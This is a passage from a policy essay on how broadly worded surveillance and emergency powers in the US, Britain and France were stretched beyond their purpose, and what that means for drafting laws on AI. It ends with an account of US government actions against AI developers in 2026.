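The main argument against requiring a warrant for these searches is that the government already holds the data lawfully. CSIS's *Section 702* compares them to the FBI reading a suspect's tax returns, and says the surveillance court has held four times that such a search is not a separate event under the Fourth Amendment, the constitutional protection against unreasonable searches. Himes, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, makes the related point in *Ranking Member Himes One Page Fact Sheet on FISA Section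 702* that agencies collect information on Americans only when a foreign target talks to them or about them. ODNI reports that from 2023 to 2025 the FBI's criminal division did not use Section 702 material to open any investigation of an American who posed no national security threat. That is good evidence that the programme hasn't become a source of ordinary prosecutions, but it is less reassuring to protesters or donors, because the search itself harms them.

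In 2024 Congress renewed the section for only two years, and in 2026 it could not agree on another renewal. Bloomberg Government's *Congress Approves Six-Week Patch of Controversial Spy Powers* (2026) reports a short extension to 12 June, which the House passed by 261 votes to 111. On 11 June the House rejected another extension, according to EPIC's *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension* (2026). The section was repealed automatically the next day.

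Collection has continued regardless. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains that existing orders last until they expire under the law's transition rules. The court had reportedly approved another year of surveillance in March. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) gives 17 March 2027 as the likely end date. It also reports that members of both parties want to restore the section before the new Congress sits, and that as of 18 November negotiators had not decided whether to put it in the annual defence bill. Intelligence chiefs say that delay would endanger lives at home and troops abroad. More than 25 civil society groups object to settling the matter in a bill that Congress has to pass. Baratta's *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (2026) suggests that the timing matters because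 the incoming Democratic majority would probably reform the programme.

### Britain's councils and the school catchment

Britain's Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000 (RIPA) set rules for covert surveillance by public bodies, including local councils. Councils could watch people secretly for the purpose of "preventing or detecting crime or of preventing disorder". This power was not limited to terrorism, although newspapers later called RIPA an anti-terror law. The act set no minimum seriousness for the crime, and a council official could approve an operation without consulting anyone outside the council.

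In early 2008 Poole council, on England's south coast, used the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000 to have an officer follow Jenny Paton, her partner and their children for about three weeks. The council wrongly suspected that the family lived outside the catchment area of a popular primary school. Poole said it was protecting honest parents from cheats, but in 2010 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance, ruled the operation unlawful because it had no proper purpose and was not necessary. Other councils used the act against people who dropped litter or let their dogs foul the pavement. The campaign group Big Brother Watch counted 8,575 authorisations by 372 councils over two years.

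The Local Government Association, which represents councils, defended most of this activity. In 2008 its chairman, Simon Milton, said councils were generally responding to residents' complaints about rogue traders, fly-tippers and benefit fraud. Much of the work was of this kind, and few people would object to a council secretly filming a lorry that dumps asbestos in a lane. Milton also told councils to stop using the powers for dog fouling and litter.

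Parliament and ministers tightened the law in two ways from November 2012. A magistrate now has to approve each use of the powers. For covert observation of the kind Poole carried out, the suspected offence must also carry a maximum sentence of at least six months in prison, with an exception for selling alcohol or tobacco to children.

Use fell steeply, but the decline had begun earlier. The surveillance commissioners' reports show that authorisations by councils and other bodies outside law enforcement dropped from 9,894 in 2008–09 to 8,477 the following year, after much bad publicity. Councils then lost much of their funding, and from 2014 central government took over their investigations of housing benefit fraud. Councils may also have carried out some surveillance outside the act that the official counts would miss. Nobody can say, therefore, how much of the fall the magistrates caused.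 The effect of the six-month rule is easier to judge. Littering and dog fouling carry only fines, so they can no longer justify covert observation under the act, however serious a council or a magistrate considers them.

### What made the words stretch

"Relevant" was the easiest of these words to stretch because it sets no limit on how distant a connection can be or how much material it can cover. It also covers more as technology improves, because once a computer can search every record for a faint pattern, every record becomes relevant to the search. An AI law that lets a testing agency demand "information relevant to catastrophic risk" would have the same defect. The agency could say that a few dangerous conversations are hidden among millions of harmless ones and ask a developer for all of them. A drafter can avoid this by naming what the agency may demand, such as the results of specified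 tests or the records of an identified account.

"Criminal offense" and "preventing or detecting crime" were fairly clear terms, but they set the threshold so low that powers suited to investigating kidnapping could also be used for littering. The remedy is to require a minimum level of seriousness, preferably one that outsiders can check, such as the maximum sentence for an offense. "Foreign intelligence information" shows the danger of a shared definition. Several powers depend on the phrase, so when Congress added drugs to it, each of those powers could expand without a separate vote. Frontier AI laws that tie testing, reporting and release duties to a single definition of catastrophic risk have the same structure.

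There is a case for flexible wording. The 1998 list of four kinds of business omitted many that could hold evidence of a terrorist plot, and the government pointed out that a prosecutor in an ordinary criminal case could already demand such records with a grand jury subpoena. If Congress had only lengthened the list, it would soon have been out of date again. The 2015 reform was a reasonable compromise. It kept "any tangible things" but required investigators to name a specific selection term. Similarly, an AI agency could have some freedom to choose which tests to run on a model if the law specified the harm those tests must measure.

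Court approval was a weaker safeguard than one might expect when the judge heard only the government and ruled in secret. Fourteen judges of the surveillance court approved the phone records programme before Congress gave the court outside advisers in 2015. The FBI's software default was a much more modest safeguard, but agents had to deal with it every time they wanted to search for an American.

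## How emergency powers outlasted and outgrew their emergencies

Legislatures write emergency powers in advance, but the powers take effect only when someone, usually a president or a minister, declares an emergency. Investigators can use a surveillance law, by contrast, at any time. The person who declares the emergency normally decides whether one exists and also receives the powers, and so has a reason to declare one. A law that let a minister halt the release of an AI model in a crisis would have the same structure.

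### How American emergencies begin and fail to end

The United States has more than a hundred emergency statutes, which presidents can use by declaring a national emergency under the National Emergencies Act of 1976. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *One Year of Trump's Energy Emergency in Context and in Court* (2026) explains how the act works. It doesn't define an emergency, but it requires the president to send Congress a proclamation, publish it and name the legal provisions the government will use. The emergency lapses after a year unless the president publishes a notice that it continues.

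Congress passed the National Emergencies Act because it had lost track of earlier emergencies. In the early 1970s, a Senate committee set out to study President Truman's 1950 declaration against "communist imperialism", the only emergency it knew of. The Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act* (2025) recounts that the committee found three more, which concerned the banking crisis of 1933, a postal strike in 1970 and foreign trade in 1971.

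One of the statutes these declarations kept active was the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917, which Congress wrote for the First World War. *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act* (Casey, Rennack and Elsea, 2024) describes how Congress extended it to peacetime emergencies in the 1930s and presidents then made it the main basis for Cold War sanctions. In 1977 Congress moved the peacetime powers into a new law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA). A president can invoke this law only in response to an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes largely from abroad.

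The 1976 act let the two chambers of Congress end any emergency by simple majorities, without the president's signature. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha*, an immigration case, that Congress cannot overturn executive decisions in this way. Two years later Congress substituted a joint resolution, which the president can veto. A president now needs only a little over a third of the votes in one chamber to keep an emergency going. This gave the president the advantage in a deadlock, although the change's sponsor, Senator Charles Mathias, argued that little would differ in practice because a disagreement between Congress and the president would end in deadlock either way.

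In 2019, majorities in both chambers of Congress voted to end the emergency President Trump had declared at the Mexican border to pay for a wall. He vetoed the resolution, and Congress could not override him. By February 2025, members had introduced 16 resolutions to end emergencies, and only one had become law, ending the COVID-19 emergency in April 2023. The National Emergencies Act requires each chamber to meet every six months to consider a vote on each emergency. Congress treats this as optional, and the Congressional Research Service found no public record of such a review between 1980 and 2005.

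The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* lists 91 declarations up to 24 June 2026. Presidents had made or renewed 47 of them within the previous year. Of those 47, 24 were more than ten years old and 12 were more than twenty. The oldest dates from 14 November 1979, ten days after Iranian students seized the American embassy in Tehran. The list records neither a renewal nor an end for several other declarations. In October 2019, 34 emergencies were in force, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2019).

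That an emergency has lasted a long time does not prove abuse, since most of these emergencies support sanctions on foreign governments, armed groups or traffickers, and many of the conflicts behind them continue. But renewal has become routine. An emergency over Iran's oil industry technically lapsed for two months in early 2018 because the yearly notice came late, and the president then renewed it as usual. Presidents have also declared emergencies to fill gaps that Congress left, including six times between 1983 and 2001 to keep export controls running after the underlying statute had expired. The last of these declarations was still in force in August 2025, seven years after Congress passed a new export law (the next section covers export controls on AI models).

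### Tariffs under a sanctions law

In February 2025 President Trump used IEEPA to impose tariffs on most goods from Canada, Mexico and China, citing drug smuggling. In April he added tariffs of at least 10 percent on imports from all trading partners, citing "large and persistent" trade deficits. The United States has run a goods deficit every year since the 1970s, so it is hard to call the deficit unusual. The government responded that no court could review the president's declaration.

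The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) lets a president "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property. On 20 February 2026, in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, the Supreme Court held 6–3 that these words do not authorise tariffs. The majority reasoned that a tariff is a tax, that the Constitution gives the taxing power to Congress, and that when Congress delegates the power to impose tariffs, it does so "clearly and with careful constraints". No president before Trump had used IEEPA for tariffs in the half-century since it passed.

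Three of the six justices in the majority, including Chief Justice Roberts, relied on the "major questions" doctrine, under which courts hesitate to read vague wording as granting a very large power. They refused to exempt emergency statutes from the doctrine, just as the Court had refused in 2023, when the Biden administration used one to cancel $430 billion of student debt. The other three thought an ordinary reading of the text was enough to decide the case. Justice Kavanaugh argued in dissent that the doctrine should not apply to foreign affairs, where Congress often means to give the president wide discretion.

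The Regulatory Review's *Trade Regulation by Emergency* (2026) calls the Supreme Court's tariff holding "narrow, but significant". The Court decided which powers an emergency declaration gives the president and left open whether the emergency was real. On 24 March the president renewed the trade-deficit emergency, although the tariffs based on it had ended. The ruling also came late. The Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that lower courts had already found the tariffs unlawful in 2025 but paused their own decisions, so the government kept collecting. More than $130 billion was at stake, according to Leadership Now Project's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, and within hours of losing, the administration imposed new tariffs under Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974. Section 122 caps tariffs at 15 percent and 150 days, so the president had at least moved to a power with limits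 anyone could check.

Congress put one limit in IEEPA that directly protects speech. Presidents may not use the law to regulate the exchange of "informational materials", such as books, films and news. In August 2020 President Trump used an emergency declared over telecommunications equipment to restrict TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app. Federal judges blocked the restrictions, partly because of this exemption, which they could apply without deciding how dangerous TikTok was. A drafter worried that rules for AI models will be used to control content could copy the exemption.

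### France: house arrest for climate activists

After terrorists killed 130 people in and around Paris on 13 November 2015, President Hollande declared a state of emergency under a 1955 law passed during the Algerian war. The law let officials order house searches and house arrests without first asking a judge. Any emergency lasting more than 12 days required parliament's consent, which the National Assembly gave a week after the attacks by 551 votes to 6. Parliament also widened the grounds for house arrest to cover anyone whose behaviour officials had "serious reasons" to consider a threat to security and public order.

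A United Nations climate conference opened in Paris on 30 November. The government banned marches and put 24 climate activists under house arrest until the conference ended. It did not accuse them of terrorism, but said it expected violent protests and that the police, already stretched by the terrorist threat, could not spare officers to contain them.

Seven activists challenged the orders in court, but on 11 December the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, refused to lift them. It held that the law did not require the danger a person posed to be linked to the danger that had justified the emergency. The government's worry about police numbers was reasonable, since earlier summits had seen riots, but the same argument would apply to any large demonstration while the terrorist threat lasted, and officials kept using it. Amnesty International counted 639 orders issued between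 November 2015 and May 2017 to keep named people away from protests, of which 574 concerned protests against a new labour law.

IEEPA does require such a link, because a president may use it only to "deal with" the threat that the declaration names. In May 2025 the US Court of International Trade relied on this as a further reason to reject the drug tariffs, finding that they pressured foreign governments and did not deal with smuggling itself. The Supreme Court did not need to settle the point.

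The French parliament extended the emergency six times before it ended on 1 November 2017. A law of 30 October 2017 put narrower versions of four emergency powers into ordinary law. Officials could still set up security zones, close places of worship, restrict a suspect's movements and search homes, but only to prevent terrorism, which would have excluded the climate activists. A judge also had to approve each search. Parliament had set these powers to expire at the end of 2020, but it postponed the date and then removed it in July 2021.

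### Britain: an Icelandic bank and an anti-terrorism act

When the Icelandic bank Landsbanki collapsed in October 2008, about 300,000 British customers had savings in its online Icesave accounts. British ministers feared that Iceland would rescue its own depositors but not the British ones. On 8 October the Treasury froze the bank's assets in Britain under the Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001, which Parliament had passed three months after the September 11 attacks.

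The wording easily covered a bank. Part 2 of the act lets the Treasury freeze assets if it reasonably believes that a foreign government or foreign resident has taken, or is likely to take, "action to the detriment of the United Kingdom's economy" or action that threatens the life or property of British nationals or residents. The test does not mention terrorism, although the bill's title and most of its publicity did. Ministers had used the bill to replace a similar economic power in a 1964 act, which had itself continued controls from the Second World War.

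The Treasury did not have to stretch the law, because the original wording was broad enough to cover the order. American delayed-notice searches came to be used mostly in drug cases in the same way. The Treasury could also say that the order protected savers, that Parliament had to approve it within 28 days, and that it withdrew the order in June 2009, after eight months. Icelanders objected most to being associated with terrorists. For a time the Treasury's website listed Landsbanki alongside al-Qaeda and the Taliban among the targets of financial sanctions, a serious matter for a bank that needs others to trade with it. An AI developer that a government listed under a weapons law would suffer similar damage, whatever the legal basis.

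### What makes governments declare and misuse emergencies

In *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions* (2018), the economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt used six elements of a constitution's emergency rules to build an index of how much power those rules give the government. They then combined information about constitutions in many countries with records of actual emergencies and looked for statistical patterns.

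*Why do governments call a state of emergency?* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2018) found that at least 137 countries had a state of emergency between 1985 and 2014. Governments were more likely to declare one over political turmoil if the country was also in an economic crisis. The wording of constitutions affected how often governments declared emergencies, even when those governments had come to power in military coups.

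*When Does Terror Induce a State of Emergency?* (2020), by the same pair, examined 79 countries with Western-style constitutions. More terrorist attacks made a declaration more likely, but governments declared fewer emergencies in election years, presumably because they thought emergencies were unpopular with voters. Repression generally rose substantially after a declaration, and countries already under an emergency were more likely to suffer further attacks. Neither result proves that the declaration was the cause, because a government that plans a crackdown may declare an emergency first, and the most threatened countries are the most likely to be under one. Still, the results give little support to the idea that the extra powers make countries safer. Research on natural disasters has found that, in disasters of equal severity, more people die where the constitution gives the executive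 greater advantages in an emergency, possibly because governments use the disaster to gain power.

*Unconstitutional States of Emergency* (Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali, 2022) compared 853 emergency declarations with the relevant constitutions and classed 115, or about 13 percent, as unconstitutional. Autocracies broke the rules more often than democracies. Declarations were also more likely to be unconstitutional where a second chamber of parliament had to approve them. This may be only because a longer procedure gives a government more rules to break, so it is not necessarily an argument against requiring a second approval.

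The 13 percent figure measures only illegality, which is one kind of misuse. The courts upheld the French house arrests, and the Landsbanki order was well within the British act, so a dataset of unlawful emergencies would miss both. If a drafter mainly fears that officials will use an AI power lawfully but for the wrong purpose, these counts understate the problem.

### Whether emergency powers ratchet upward

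In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), the economic historian Robert Higgs described a ratchet effect in government. The state grows in a crisis and shrinks afterwards, but not to its former size, because new agencies survive and people get used to them. Lawyers add that court rulings upholding emergency powers become precedents. When the Supreme Court upheld the removal of Japanese Americans from the West Coast in 1944, Justice Robert Jackson warned in dissent that the principle behind the ruling "lies about like a loaded weapon", ready for any official with a plausible claim of urgent need.

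In *Terror in the Balance* (2007), the American law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule reject the argument that emergency powers ratchet upward. They say its supporters have not identified a mechanism that would push the law in only one direction, since habit and precedent can equally well preserve limits that a country adopts in disgust after a war. American history also seems to contradict the argument, since the government suspended important rights during the Civil War and both world wars and restored them afterwards, and Americans today have stronger civil liberties than before any of those wars. Even a permanent increase in power may be justified if a crisis has revealed a permanent danger. Posner and Vermeule also warn that a government that worries too much about precedent may do too little in a real emergency.

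Most of the individual emergency measures were lifted or narrowed. Britain unfroze Landsbanki's assets, the climate activists went free when the conference ended, Congress closed the COVID-19 emergency, and the Supreme Court ended the IEEPA tariffs. France's 2017 law kept fewer powers than the state of emergency had allowed.

The statutes behind these measures fit the ratchet argument better. Britain's wartime control over foreign money survived through 1964 and 2001 into 2008. The US Congress restricted emergency powers in 1976 and 1977, but presidents then widened their use of the 1977 act. Casey and colleagues describe its targets spreading from foreign governments to terrorists, hackers and people connected with the International Criminal Court. France's four powers remained in force after their expiry date. A government that has finished with a power can simply stop using it, but repealing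 it takes parliamentary time and exposes ministers to blame if an attack follows.

American law since *Chadha* also contains the mechanism that Posner and Vermeule found missing. The president can start or renew an emergency with a notice, but ending it over the president's objection takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers of Congress. This imbalance doesn't depend on panic or habit. It arose by accident, when the Supreme Court's ruling invalidated the legislative veto but left the president's emergency powers in force. Congress could correct it by making emergencies lapse unless it votes to keep them. H.R. 3908, a 2025 bill, would do this after 20 days in session, and a draft House bill from June 2026 would require a vote on every renewal. A 2019 proposal had wide support in both parties but exempted IEEPA, the law behind all but three of the emergencies then in force.

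### Who should judge the emergency

There are sensible reasons for letting the executive decide. It has the intelligence reports, it can act overnight, and voters know whom to blame. Posner and Vermeule think judges should defer to it in a crisis, because judges then know even less than usual about the danger and a mistaken refusal could lead to deaths. American courts have almost always accepted a president's word that an emergency exists.

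This arrangement depends on restraint. Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center told Axios that after *Chadha* presidents relied mainly on "norms" and "self-restraint", until the 2019 border declaration (*Trump's United States of Emergency*, 2025). In January 2025 President Trump declared an energy emergency while American oil production was at a record high. Lawfare calculated that he was on pace to issue six and a half times as many emergency orders in his second term as the average for presidential terms this century, excluding orders under IEEPA. The election-year finding suggests governments fear that voters will punish a false alarm, but voters might do so only if they can tell that it is false. They would find that difficult if the alarm were about an AI model whose test results are secret.

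Requiring parliament's approval is only a partial safeguard. French deputies had to approve every extension and did so six times, since few politicians want to risk voting against an emergency shortly before an attack. A vote still forces a government to explain itself, and it stops an emergency from continuing merely because nobody has objected.

Courts were much more willing to enforce limits on what an emergency power could do than to judge whether an emergency existed. American judges would not decide whether a trade deficit was an emergency or TikTok a threat, but they did rule that a tariff was a tax and that videos were informational materials. The French court had no comparable wording to apply. An emergency power over AI is therefore safer if its limits do not depend on anyone's opinion of the crisis. The statute could name the risk and the test result required before the power is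 used, allow only a pause in release, and forbid any order about lawful content. A minister could still exaggerate the danger, but could not use a pause over biological weapons to change what the model tells people about an election.

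## How the US government used security powers over AI in 2026

In the first half of 2026 the Trump administration restricted the use or release of American AI models three times. The Pentagon excluded Anthropic's Claude from its supply chain, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block foreigners from using two new models, and the White House asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6. Congress had not written a process for restricting an AI model, so officials relied on procurement law, export-control law and, with OpenAI, a request. In the same months the president signed an order that set up a voluntary review scheme and disclaimed any licensing requirement.

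Leaks, court filings and company statements make the sequence of events fairly clear. The government's motives are harder to establish, because it has published little of its evidence and much of what we know about its reasoning comes from unnamed officials.

### The Pentagon's supply-chain designation

The first dispute was over Anthropic's contract terms, which limited the use of Claude for domestic mass surveillance and in fully autonomous lethal weapons, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). The Pentagon wanted the limits dropped, and Anthropic refused. Early in 2026 the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label that the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* describes as usually reserved for foreign adversaries.

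The Pentagon issued two designations against Anthropic under different laws, and the courts have disagreed about them. In March a federal judge in California ruled against one in a preliminary decision, which the Brennan Center summarises as finding an unconstitutional abuse of executive power. In August the court found that this designation was retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit appeals court upheld the other, made under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The majority held that the Pentagon had ample support for treating the continued use of Claude as a national-security risk, and accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a danger in itself.

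An army has good reason to worry about a supplier that can alter or withdraw a tool because it disapproves of a mission. President Trump's security memorandum of 5 June made policy out of this concern. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* quotes the memorandum's instruction that no company should be able to "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system that American forces depend on. But a customer who dislikes a supplier's terms can usually buy elsewhere, and formally labelling the supplier a security risk does more damage than ending its contract.

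On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argued that the ruling gives the Secretary of War "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. It also said the secretary had not given it the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. The court had apparently not decided by 20 November, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) judged a rehearing likely, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

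The two courts' conclusions conflict less than they appear to. A finding of retaliation depends on why officials acted, but a finding that the record supports their decision need not, and an official can have both a defensible reason and a bad motive. In making the designation, officials reused an existing tool, applying a label associated with hostile foreign suppliers to an American company in a dispute over contract terms. If the appeals court has read the 2018 act correctly, the act's original wording was also broad enough to allow this, much as Britain's anti-terrorism act was broad enough to cover an Icelandic bank.

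### The order of 2 June and the unpublished framework

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The company gave access only to selected partners. According to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, the Treasury secretary and the chairman of the Federal Reserve called an urgent meeting with leading financial executives. The president's economic adviser Kevin Hassett suggested licensing AI models as the government licenses new medicines.

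The White House's draft was much milder, but it still nearly failed. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) describes how officials cancelled a signing ceremony in May about three hours before it was due to start, when some of the invited executives were already flying in. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser until March, had phoned President Trump that morning and reportedly told him that people in the industry feared a voluntary review would become a de facto licensing regime. Trump signed a revised version on 2 June that cut the government's early access to new models from 90 days to 30.

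The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* requires agencies to build a classified benchmark of "advanced cyber capabilities". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models score high enough to be "covered frontier models". Developers may ask whether a model qualifies, let the government examine it for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it, and work with officials to choose those partners. Under Section 3(c), nothing "in this section" authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement.

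On paper the order's mandate is narrow, with one listed risk, a measured threshold and no compulsory duty. Section 3(c), its main protection, creates no licensing power, but it is weaker than it sounds because it leaves in place any power an agency already holds under another law. The order's closing provisions preserve all such powers and add that nobody can enforce the order against the government in court. Ten days later the Commerce Department used one of those powers to impose a licence requirement on Anthropic.

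The voluntary framework was due on 1 August. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that officials said they had met the deadline but would not release the text, although the order did not classify it. One official said the White House was not going to "broadcast" everything that was unclassified. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), which covers a 4 August briefing for invited companies, says the framework applies to closed models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities and national-security risks but does not clearly define either term. The framework leaves out open models, whose files anyone can download.

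If that account is right, the framework is already looser than the order behind it. The benchmark measures only cyber capabilities, but officials could interpret an undefined "national security risk" to include a model's answers on almost any subject that worried them. Outsiders cannot check whether the framework is being expanded in this way. Its text was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), on the framework's lack of incident reporting, had found the day before that even the participating companies were largely relying on memory.

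### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of trusted partners. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards, and the government learned of this.

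At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign staff. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone that evening. Britain's AI Security Institute, which had been testing the models, also lost access.

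The letter was an "is informed" notice, which the Commerce Department uses to tell a company privately that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The notice takes effect immediately, without the public consultation a new rule would need. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* says the department has sent such letters fairly regularly to makers of chips and chip equipment, usually about specific customers in China who might be involved in weapons work. The article calls the breadth of the June order unprecedented.

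According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the two provisions the letter cited support it to different degrees. The first, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, concerns military-intelligence uses by users from a defined set of countries that includes Russia, China and Venezuela. The letter did not identify any such use, and it adopted a general definition of foreign national that covers anyone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful resident of the United States. It therefore applied equally to a Canadian programmer in Toronto and a Russian intelligence officer. The second, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), is broader and allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security, but it still concerns exports.

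### Whether using a hosted model is an export

A hosted model runs on its developer's computers, and users send it questions over the internet. Two kinds of export under American rules might apply. One is sending a controlled item out of the country. The other is a "deemed export", in which someone in the United States releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person.

The item most clearly open to control is the model's weights, the billions of numbers that allow anyone with enough computing power to run a copy. If a foreign employee of Anthropic can open the weight files, the company has probably released technology to that person. Ordinary users never receive the weights, and *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) concludes that a control on the weights alone would not reach those users.

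The government must therefore argue that a user who receives answers from a model has received the technology behind it. The department's earlier guidance makes this difficult. In 2016 it said that "potential access" to technology is not a release, because such access does not reveal the technology. It has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the rules to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

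The best reply is that users can extract a lot from a model just by asking it questions. In distillation, a rival laboratory sends a model a huge number of prompts and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese companies of doing this. But the *Harvard Law Review* essay points out that engineers can also, with much effort, reconstruct a program's source code from the version that customers run, yet the deemed-export rule exempts that version.

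Rozenshtein also suggests that an answer might itself be an export if it helped someone build a controlled hacking tool, because the rules define technology to include information necessary to develop or use other controlled items. This theory comes closest to the actual danger, but it would justify controls on particular answers, not on the whole models the letter named. It would also let officials license the text of answers, which is worrying for anyone concerned about content control.

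Rozenshtein called the legal framework "facially plausible" on 15 June, the day before Bloomberg published the letter. The *Harvard Law Review* essay, which draws on the letter's text, calls the legal backing "novel and uncertain", which is probably fairer, at least for ordinary users. The order combines a new official interpretation of "export" with the reuse of a tool built for shipments to particular customers.

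On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company whose software for lawyers depended on Anthropic's models, asked a federal court in Washington to set the order aside. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that some of Legion's developers were Canadians working from Canada. Legion also argued that the models' output counts as "informational materials", the category that had protected TikTok from emergency sanctions. Anthropic did not join the suit, and the government lifted the controls a week after Legion sued.

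### A real risk, or a minor flaw

Sacks, by then outside the government, made its case publicly. According to Rozenshtein's summary, Sacks said that a partner trusted by both sides had demonstrated the flaw, and that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix it or withdraw the model, but Anthropic had refused. Sacks said the flaw enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and accused the company of putting its consumer product ahead of safety. The Atlantic Council quotes a senior White House official who told Politico that the controls were "a last resort", used only after officials had spent hours begging Anthropic to cooperate.

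This case is stronger than some critics allow. Anthropic itself described Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 used the same underlying model, so only its safeguards kept the public from using those abilities. If the safeguards had failed badly, attackers could have used the model against hospitals or banks within days, and officials could not have published the details without helping the attackers. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had written that same week that the government should be able to block dangerous releases. In *The Anthropic episode*, Christakis accepts that the order may have reflected a legitimate cybersecurity concern and rejects the view that Washington was deliberately demonstrating a "kill switch" against Europe.

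Anthropic replied that the flaw was narrow. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the company had received only verbal evidence, and that the weaknesses found in other software were minor and already known. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that in later tests, several less capable models, including one from OpenAI, could do the same work. Anthropic was testing its own product, but more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made a similar point in an open letter, and the government never publicly identified a specific threat. Anthropic also reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests frontier models, judged both the old and new safeguards extremely strong.

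The government restored access in stages. On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5, while reserving the right to "reevaluate and adjust" the licence requirement, according to Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*. He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, nineteen days after the shutdown. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases, but it also blocked lawful users' harmless requests more often during routine coding.

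The terms covered much more than the flaw. The Atlantic Council reports Lutnick as saying that Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity, coordinate with the government on future models and restrict Mythos 5 to approved American organisations. Anthropic's own list of commitments includes early government access to new models and their safeguards, and computing power for government research. Some of this continued nearly two years of earlier cooperation, and Anthropic may have been willing to do much of it anyway, but it made the commitments while the government was keeping the company's best product off the market. This was expansion by informal pressure, because a dispute over one weakness in one model led to commitments about models that did not yet exist. None of the reported terms concerned what the models may tell people about politics.

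### The limited release of GPT-5.6

While Fable 5 was still offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to release its next model only to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it opened GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies.

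OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says that such a process should not become "the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from users and from people defending computer systems. OpenAI said it agreed to the process because that was the surest way to reach a broad release within weeks. CAISI tested the model further, and OpenAI launched it publicly on 9 July.

A source close to the talks told Axios that the government had given OpenAI the green light. A White House official disputed this in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), saying "No such permission is required or granted" and that the timing and scope of releases were entirely up to the companies. The official was right about the law, but OpenAI still waited until officials were satisfied, having just seen what happened to a competitor that reportedly refused a request.

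This is a clear example of the informal-pressure route. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the result a de facto licensing regime whose requirements nobody, including the administration, knew. The government can fairly reply that it had to improvise, because the framework was not due for another five weeks and models were improving faster than it could write rules. The request also came after OpenAI had been previewing GPT-5.6 to officials for a month. A two-week delay is worth accepting if it prevents a serious attack. But because the restriction was only a request, officials did not have to produce a written finding, and there was no order to challenge.

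### What the record supports about motive

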